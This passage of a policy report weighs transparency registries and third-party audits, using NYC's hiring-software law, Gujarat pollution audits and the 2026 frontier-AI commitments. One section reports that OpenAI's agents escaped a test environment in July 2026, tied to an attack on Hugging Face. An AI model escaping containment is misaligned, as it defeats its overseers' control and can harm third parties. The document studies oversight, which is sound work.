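The 2024 edition provides one of the better examples of companies doing new work to answer questions. Wan and colleagues report that companies prepared standardised reports and developed internal transparency processes for the index. Some also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its model had taken between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and had emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The emissions range is so wide that it looks like an estimate made for the index, though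 the company may have had it already. AI21 disclosed neither figure in 2025.

### Why the scores fell in 2025

The fall from 58 to 41 is harder to interpret because the researchers had changed the scoring criteria. They added seven indicators on what companies do after releasing a model, such as reporting security incidents, and four on how people use it. They also made some existing indicators more demanding. For example, companies now had to disclose all the risks they had considered, when describing several had previously been enough to get credit. One new indicator covers how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to measure its abilities, and no company disclosed enough to pass.

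The researchers had also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But newcomers can't explain the whole fall. xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, 14 each, and without them the average would still have been only about 46. Six companies that had taken part in 2024 also lost points:

- Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5 and Google 6.
- OpenAI lost 14.
- Meta lost 29, about half its score.
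- Mistral lost 37, more than two-thirds of its score.

Scores fell partly because some companies put less effort into reporting. Mistral and Anthropic had sent reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to search for the information themselves, and companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Meta's fall is more informative because Meta was not among the six companies whose information the researchers had to find.

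Wan and colleagues are right that some companies withdrew information. AI21, for example, stopped disclosing its energy and carbon figures, although the new edition still covered both. But the averages don't show how much of the 17-point fall came from such withdrawals and how much from harder questions. Comparing the same companies on only the indicators that stayed the same would separate the two.

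The scores may partly reflect companies' incentives. IBM, Writer and AI21 scored highest, and all three sell mainly to businesses, whose buyers are used to sending questionnaires. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. They are the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

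The index mostly measures what developers disclose, so it provides little evidence about their practices. A developer can get the point on model theft by describing its security measures, whether they are strong or weak. A few indicators do depend on conduct. To pass the one on bug bounties, for example, a company must run a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its model. OpenAI passed it in 2025 and Anthropic did not. The indicator was new that year, so there is no trend yet. If more companies pass in later editions, that would be evidence of a change in practice, although it would be unclear whether the index had caused it.

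The index may have had more influence through legislation. Its first edition contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and to a bill in the US Congress. A company that ignored its score might still have to disclose the same information by law.

### New York City's hiring-software law

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. The law is stricter than a self-attestation scheme in that an outsider does the test, but the employer still decides whether its software falls under the law, and the city keeps no central register.

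The auditor compares how often the software favours different groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the software advances 100 of the men (50%) and 84 of the women (42%). The women's impact ratio is 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply just by publishing it.

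For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as if looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The employers studied were likely to hire Cornell students, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might give human judgement enough weight to fall outside the law. It might also have put the audit in an obscure part of its site, where the students missed it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey,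 23 said the law did not apply to them.

One of the other employers gave the study's clearest example of changed conduct. It said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. Applicants in the city avoided whatever bias the tools had, but the employer hadn't necessarily made the tools fairer for applicants elsewhere.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, though it may have just stopped using the software. A poor result can help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case,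 which could cost the employer far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day. An employer with a poor result is therefore worse off publishing it, and is unlikely to be penalized for staying silent.

### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 audits that researchers had found by November 2024. These audits are the strongest evidence in the AI field that a duty to publish can make companies carry out tests as well as write about them. Some employers would probably have tested their software anyway (nobody knows how many), but few had any reason to put the results online before the law required it.

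But the audits were often poor. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors generally leave them out of the calculation. Suppose that in the example above the software also rejected 80 applicants who hadn't stated their sex, and that all of them were women. The women's true selection rate would be 84 out of 280, or 30%, and the impact ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.84. That is the worst case, and the true ratio would usually be higher. But Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for missing data, many tools that appeared to pass could have had ratios below 0.8.

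The researchers also found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all of them use software to process job applications, although not all of that software makes or shapes decisions in a way that the law covers. Finding and processing the audits took hundreds of hours. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. A central registry that kept old entries, as STAR does, would have solved this problem at little cost.

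### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department in charge. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

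The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the independence of those who did the published audits and the data they used. All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers. The department hardly used the technical experts available elsewhere in the city government. Reading an entry is therefore a weak check when the reader lacks both the expertise and the time to question it.

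The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and promised closer reviews, including demonstrations of the software. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. An employer that publishes nothing will still face little risk unless an applicant realizes that software was involved and complains.

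### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI, such as hiring, that it generally treats as high-risk, and providers must register systems for those uses in an EU database. A provider can decide that its own system is exempt because it doesn't pose a significant risk. A program that only reformats job applications might qualify. The provider must still write down its reasons and register the exempt system.

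The European Commission proposed to drop the duty to register exempt systems in a package of amendments meant to reduce the burden on companies. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, put it back, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It keeps the duty but requires less information about these systems. National authorities can ask to see the provider's assessment.

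New York's experience supports the legislators. An employer there that decides the law doesn't apply leaves no trace of the decision, so neither researchers nor officials know whom to question. In the EU, the same decision should produce an entry naming the company. An official who sees that one of a dozen similar hiring tools is registered as exempt can then ask the company why. The Commission's objection still has some force, because if a system really poses little risk, registering it costs money and clutters the database with entries that few people need.

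It is too early to look for any effect on practice. The main duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt from these duties unless the provider substantially modifies them, which gives companies a reason to launch early. The database also can't identify a provider that decides its system falls outside the listed uses, because that provider has nothing to register, and its silence will be as hard to interpret as a New York employer's.

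## What has third-party auditing added in other industries?

Outside audits have sometimes made companies' claims more accurate and changed what companies do, but hiring an auditor is not enough. Starting in 2005, American chemical companies had to obtain outside certification, but researchers found no clear fall in pollution or accidents. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors routinely reported that polluting factories met legal limits when they didn't. Researchers then changed who chose and paid the auditors and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The reports became much more truthful, and pollution fell.

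### Responsible Care after certification

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, originally assessed themselves. From 2005, each had to hire an accredited auditing firm, which visited the company's headquarters and some of its plants. Members had to pass their first audit by the end of 2007 and renew their certificate every three years after that.

Other chemical companies didn't have to get third-party certification, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after the requirement began. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents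 at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

Both studies could have missed a real benefit. An earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), covered 935 plants and gives enough detail to judge how large a benefit it could have missed. Its main percentage estimate is that certification raised members' emissions by about 5%, with a margin of error from a 12% fall to a 26% rise. It would probably have detected a cut of a quarter, but could easily have missed a cut of 8%, which is what the British carbon disclosure law seems to have achieved.

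The accident study was much less likely to detect an effect. A draft with a larger sample, Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), included only 150 accidents in 16 years, 55 of them at members' plants. A member's plant had about a 0.8% chance of an accident in any year. The margin of error includes a fall of 0.4 percentage points, so certification could have halved the accident rate without the researchers detecting it.

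The emissions draft also contains some hints of a benefit. Measured in pounds instead of percentages, members' releases fell relative to other plants by about 17% of their average, but this result was only marginally significant and did not hold up in most of the other calculations. Counting pounds gives the biggest polluters more weight, so certification may have reduced releases at a few large plants. Members also did better in 2009 and 2010 than in 2005. The new systems may have taken years to have an effect, or the recession may have hit members' products harder.

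If certification did achieve little, one likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress. The company had to show progress, but the standard set no limit on emissions, so a plant with an excellent system could release far more than its neighbour. Members also had little to fear from failure, since the trade association had never expelled one for non-compliance. There was also less for an auditor to add by 2002, because the law then covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988.

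The studies can't show which of these reasons mattered, because every member went through the same kind of certification. There is also some evidence that checking management systems can help. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an environmental standard, and Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified to that standard cut pollution more than others did. But those plants had chosen to seek certification, so selection may explain part of the difference. The same uncertainty applies to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI, which also cover a management system.

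### Audited and unaudited carbon figures

Companies that report their emissions to CDP, the climate-disclosure non-profit, can choose to have a third party verify the figures. Hsueh's *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022) compared large American companies that disclosed in different ways between 2011 and 2016. Total emissions rose at companies that had adopted carbon management practices but had not taken more advanced steps, such as having a third party audit their disclosures.

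This doesn't prove that audits work, because the companies with audits had often taken other advanced steps too. The audit may only have identified companies that were already serious about emissions. Regulation is another possible explanation. However, *Do Climate Change and Broader ESG Disclosures Really Work?* (Hsueh, 2022), a plainer account of the research, reports that the increase was led by financial, health care and other consumer-oriented companies, which were under less pressure from planned federal climate rules than power companies were. Hsueh used that difference in pressure to account for companies choosing whether to disclose, but the audits were not assigned at random.

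Disclosure without an audit was not worthless either. Companies that reported to CDP reduced their emissions per employee, though not necessarily their total emissions.

In *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024) studied assurance, an outside check of a company's reported figures. Companies with assurance reported a carbon intensity 9.5% higher than their peers', and afterwards reduced it by 3.3%. After accounting for assurance, the researchers found no evidence that companies with science-based emissions targets cut their future emissions.

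The higher figures may mean that auditors find emissions that companies would otherwise leave out. If so, hiring an auditor can make a company look worse. Suppose two similar companies both emit 109.5 tonnes for every million dollars of sales, but the one without an auditor overlooks some sources and reports 100. The audited company reports 109.5 and then cuts its emissions by 3.3%, to 105.9. An investor who compares the published figures will still prefer the unaudited company, which has made no cuts. This is partly why Berg and colleagues want assurance to be compulsory wherever carbon reporting is.

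Berg told MIT Sloan that hiring an outside assurer is a sign of serious intent, so the 3.3% cut may be another selection effect. An audit could also help by showing managers where their emissions come from, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

The case that audits improve the figures themselves is stronger. *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that the share of American companies' ESG reports with outside assurance rose from 16% in 2010 to 46% in 2020. Shawn Shi, one of the researchers behind those numbers, says that voluntarily disclosed figures are of higher quality when a third party helps verify them, though he is describing a change in disclosure rather than in emissions.

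### Factories that chose their own auditors

The best evidence on auditing comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Every factory in the trial already had to be audited, so the trial compared two ways of organising audits and does not show what would happen without them.

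Since 1996, Gujarat had required many highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

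But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them little more than a formal review.

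### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly selected about half, 233 plants, for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
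- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. They did not warn the auditors, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it.

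The auditors' particulate readings also clustered suspiciously, with nearly three-quarters between 75% and 100% of the limit, whereas the true readings were widely scattered. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one that passes but isn't implausibly low.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
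| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the particulate readings show that some auditors still altered their numbers slightly. The improvement can't be due only to better auditors volunteering to work under the new rules, because fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2010 and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied.

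### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged separate measurements at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

Biochemical oxygen demand, one of the water measures, reflects how much oxygen a plant's waste will use up in a river. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191. If this measure improved by the average amount for water pollutants, it fell by about 61 milligrams per litre, a large cut that would still leave a typical plant far over the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

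A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations, but 0.11 is a sensible lower estimate.

The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay had an effect. The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people repeating the measurements might have begun to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

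### What an audit needs

The old Gujarat audits failed even though the auditors could enter the plants, had instructions to measure pollution directly, and reported to a regulator that could close a plant. But the auditors lacked independence from the companies they audited. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires its auditor directly. SOC 2 examinations work the same way. A large audit firm may resist pressure from one client to protect its reputation with the others, but the 2008 financial crisis suggested that reputation alone isn't enough. Assigning auditors also has a drawback, because an auditor may need a long time to understand a complicated business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

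An independent auditor still needs access to the company's normal operations. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both the old and new rules, so a plant could switch on its pollution-control equipment just for the day. The engineering colleges' unannounced visits made it harder for plants to do this.

The auditor should also test results. Responsible Care's auditors had access to plants, but their certificates set no standard for how much pollution companies released and only described how companies managed it. Checking a management system is easier where results are hard to measure, and it may catch a company that has no system, but it can't show whether a system works.

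Finally, somebody has to act on a bad result. In Gujarat, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Almost all of the reduction in pollution appears to have come from the dirtiest fifth of readings. The regulator now had far more accurate figures for plants only moderately over the limit, but it still seldom imposed a serious penalty on them, and there was little sign that they cleaned up.

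## How far are AI developers' attestations from an independent audit?

A company can attest to its practices just by signing a statement, but an auditor needs access to the systems the statement describes. Few outsiders have such access at AI developers. According to a proposal from January 2026, the best outside assessments reach only the lowest of four levels of assurance, and most fall short of that. Six large companies have since promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but they have not said when the auditors must finish.

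### Following one claim about model weights

Suppose a developer states in a registry that only authorised staff can access its model weights. The statement would be true even if the developer had authorised all 2,000 of its employees, and a reader of the entry can do little except notice that the claim is vague.

In a document review, an auditor asks for the access policy, the list of authorised people, the records of past reviews of that list, and a diagram showing where the company stores the weights. The auditor might check, for example, that the 40 people named in the policy are the same 40 people on the list. A careless company would often fail even this check. But the company wrote all the documents, and none of them shows how the storage system is configured.

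To inspect the system, the auditor needs read-only access to the permission settings, or an engineer who will open them while the auditor watches. The auditor also needs staff records to compare them with. In this invented case, 63 accounts can copy the weights:

- 40 belong to the people on the list.
- 11 belong to people who have moved to other teams.
- 12 are automated accounts that run training jobs, and 90 other engineers can start jobs through them.

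Up to 141 people can therefore copy the weights. The manager who filled in the registry entry may have read the policy and sincerely believed it. The auditor could also ask an engineer who isn't on the list to try copying a harmless file stored beside the weights, then check whether the system blocks the attempt and whether anyone notices.

An inspection covers one date, and only the systems that the auditor knows about. Somebody might restore the old permissions the following week, or a forgotten copy might remain on a backup server. In continuous verification, the company's systems automatically report permission changes and large file transfers to the auditor, who investigates anything odd. This requires a permanent connection and a way to confirm that the reports are complete. A company determined to deceive could keep a second copy on machines that don't report, so the auditor would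 also have to account for all the company's hardware.

| Check | Access the outsider needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registry answer | None | The claim is vague, mistaken or false |
| Document review | Policies, lists and review records | The systems don't match the documents |
| Inspection | Permission settings, logs, staff records and interviews | Permissions change later, or a copy sits elsewhere |
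| Continuous verification | A permanent feed from the systems, and proof that it is complete | The company hides hardware from the feed |

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of how much an auditor has taken on trust. It defines a frontier audit as one in which an outside body verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep access to non-public information, so even an expert reading of a registry entry doesn't count.

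| AI Assurance Level (AAL) | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
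| AAL-3 | The same wide range of systems and processes, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not materially deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe whole audits, so they only roughly match the steps in the weights example. An AAL-1 auditor might read the access policy and check the settings for one product. An AAL-2 auditor would also ask for the permissions for the research cluster and talk to the engineers who use it. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be confident that no secret copy of the weights existed.

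Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, meaning that few assessments get that far. Most outside assessors work from public information and test the same products anyone can use. A company can therefore truthfully announce that independent experts have assessed its model even if those experts saw no private information.

The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the kind of failure that OpenAI had in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company ignored them. An auditor who interviewed staff and read internal records might have learned this, but an evaluator who tested only OpenAI's released models could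 not have. Brundage and colleagues had recommended both practices six months before the attack, and also wanted audits to cover systems that a company uses only internally. OpenAI might have ignored an auditor as it did its own staff, though an auditor who reported to the board would have been harder to ignore.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. These organisations would gain work if developers adopted the proposal. The levels are still a sensible vocabulary, but nobody has yet shown that an AAL-2 audit makes a developer behave better than an AAL-1 audit.

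### What outside checking exists in late 2026

Developers often invite specialist evaluators to test a model before its release, and some quote the findings in the model's documentation. The evaluators may get access that the public doesn't have. But they usually work under private contracts, and the developer has a lot of influence over when they test, what they test and what they can publish. If an evaluator finds nothing alarming but had only a week to test, readers need to know about the time limit. Evaluators also mostly study how a model behaves, so they would seldom discover the 141 people in the weights example.

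Government testing has produced the most direct evidence that outside checks change AI developers' practice. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers dealt with before release. It isn't clear how serious the problems were, or whether the companies would have found them anyway. Testing before release also can't cover a company's conduct during the earlier months of training and internal use.

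Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers more of how a company is run but examines its models in less depth. The company decides which products and activities the certificate will cover, assesses their risks, and writes a statement listing the standard's controls that apply and explaining why it left out any others. A certification body reviews these documents, then visits the company, where it interviews staff and samples records to check that employees follow the documents. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

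An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checking the claim about weights would probably ask whether the company had identified theft as a risk, who was responsible for managing that risk, and whether that person had carried out the planned reviews. Those questions might lead the company to discover its 12 automated accounts. But the standard doesn't limit how many people can have access, and, as with SOC 2, the company could leave out its research cluster. The certificate has the same weakness as the chemical industry's certified management systems, which did not clearly reduce pollution.

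Companies can also hire an auditor for a narrower purpose. For example, a company that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 gets technical tests of its AI agents every quarter, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Quarterly tests suit a product that changes every few weeks much better than annual ones do. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

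On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. They promised to do four main things:

- monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from getting into other systems
- give internal teams enough authority to deal with the risks they find
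- bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the findings and the company's response.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Asked about misuse of the models, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with it. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which brought the Safe Harbor cases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

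The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
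| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check whether the company is complying |

There is no date for completing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline in the table without an auditor having examined anything. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to monitor.

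The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to check against. The board committee is then supposed to review compliance by the end of January, when few auditors could have finished a serious investigation, so it will probably have to rely on what management tells it.

Appointing an auditor early could help if the auditor spotted gaps in the draft standards. But Desai warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not be objective when it later evaluates them. She runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells this kind of work, so she has a commercial interest in strict qualifications for auditors. She is still right in her main criticism, that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer that paid a consultancy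 to read its policies for two weeks would have hired an external auditor, and so would one that gave ten specialists three months inside its research cluster.

The deadlines improve on the 2023 White House commitments, which had no monitoring system. A company has either hired an auditor or it hasn't, so by January journalists can ask each one whom it hired and what the auditor may look at. Companies also tend to meet such deadlines, as several did when they published their safety frameworks around the date set in Seoul. If a company still won't describe the auditor's scope in the new year, that will be a fairly clear sign that it didn't take the promise seriously.

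### Who should choose, pay and check the auditors?

Several of the companies might prefer to set up their own body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, can fine them or expel them from the industry, and answers to a government regulator. An AI body could hire experts quickly and apply the same tests to every member. But without FINRA's powers and a regulator above it, it might end up like the chemical industry's association, which never expelled a member for breaking its code.

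The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, addresses the auditor's incentives more directly by proposing a clearinghouse that would assign evaluators to developers and pay them, so evaluators could not expect more work in return for leniency. This proposal has the best evidence behind it, because the trial in Gujarat that made pollution audits more truthful included both assigned auditors and central payment. A clearinghouse could also copy the trial's repeat measurements by sending a second team to redo some of the tests without telling the first team which ones. The comparison has limits, since methods for measuring soot from a chimney are much more settled than methods for measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

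Singapore accredits assessors. An accreditation body checks the methods, equipment and competence of the certification bodies that examine companies. The British government has put more emphasis on professional standards for individual auditors, such as a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills. Either approach would help a buyer recognise an incompetent auditor, but auditors would still be tempted to please paying clients. Gujarat's auditors often gave in to that temptation, although they were qualified and certified.

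Brundage and colleagues would combine several of these measures. They want an accreditation programme, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people can move between AI companies and audit firms. They would also have a non-profit "auditor of auditors" oversee the audit firms, like the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

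All these arrangements depend on developers choosing to take part, which is the argument for a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals made by early December 2026. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. All three would allow the government to block dangerous models, but the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it is less clear what a developer would have to do to pass. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but not to hire an auditor to check that they do.

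The case for combining mandatory audits with a clearinghouse is stronger than the case for either alone. A law that required audits but let each developer choose its auditor would reproduce the system that failed in Gujarat, and if the clearinghouse were voluntary, it would mostly attract developers with little to hide.

### Objections to auditing frontier developers

Companies that agree to audits bear an expense that their rivals avoid. The Pentagon suspended outside security assessments in July because of the same complaint. But that scheme would have covered about 80,000 companies, many of them small, whereas there are perhaps a dozen or two frontier developers, most of them very rich. One audit can also serve many readers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 business customers each spend $5,000 questioning the same developer. They would spend $5 million in total and see only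 the developer's answers. A $2 million audit would be cheaper, and the auditor would look at the systems.

Brundage and colleagues admit that some of the cost of auditing is unavoidable, and that the cost rises with the level of assurance. They would therefore save the most intensive audits for the most capable systems. They also worry that careful developers will be at a disadvantage if only some take part, which is a reason to require audits of all developers. Desai adds that smaller developers will go without audits unless there is a version they can afford.

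The need for secrecy is a more serious problem. An auditor's notes on who can access a model's weights, and how, would help a thief steal them. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets, and a full account of how a model's safeguards failed could help people bypass those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences. A few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive records on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

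This seems a good answer to the company's worry, but the public still has to rely on a summary of evidence it can't see. Readers of confidential SOC 2 reports had the same problem, and the Delve allegations emerged only because somebody found the drafts. The more an audit depends on secret evidence, the more it matters that someone other than the client selects the auditor and that another body inspects the auditor's files.

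The third difficulty is that qualified auditors are scarce. An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand machine learning, computer security and how organisations hide bad news from themselves. People with the technical skills can usually earn more at the companies they would be auditing. However, there are so few frontier developers that a few good teams could audit them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms with different specialities should work together.

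Having so few clients also makes AI auditors dependent on each one. A large accountancy firm can afford to lose a client, but an AI auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left. Waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors would protect independence, but they would also reduce the number of available candidates. Paying auditors from a central fund would make them less dependent on any one developer without reducing that number.

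The last objection is that there is no agreed standard to audit against. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when something important changes. For example, a finding that 40 people can access the weights might expire as soon as the company copies the weights to a new data centre.

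This objection applies to some claims more than others. An auditor needs no new science to count the people with access to the weights, or to check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it waited for the results before releasing the model, and how long it took to notice its last security incident. No one has an equally reliable way to establish that a model won't try to evade its developer's control. Auditors could start with the first kind of claim now and report the second as unresolved. Customers may read a clean report on access controls as a verdict on the whole company, as they did with the TRUSTe seal. Desai's suggestion that every report should state what the assessor left out would help, but only if the statement appears next to the conclusion and not in an appendix.

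## Which registry rules are most likely to change practice?

A registry is most likely to change practice if its operator checks answers at random and a company loses more by answering falsely than it would have spent on the practice. The evidence for other common rules is weaker. Several of them mainly make entries more informative, which also makes it possible to check the entries. Nobody has compared AI registries with different rules, so the evidence comes from other fields, mostly environmental programmes.

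### Strict and lax programmes compared

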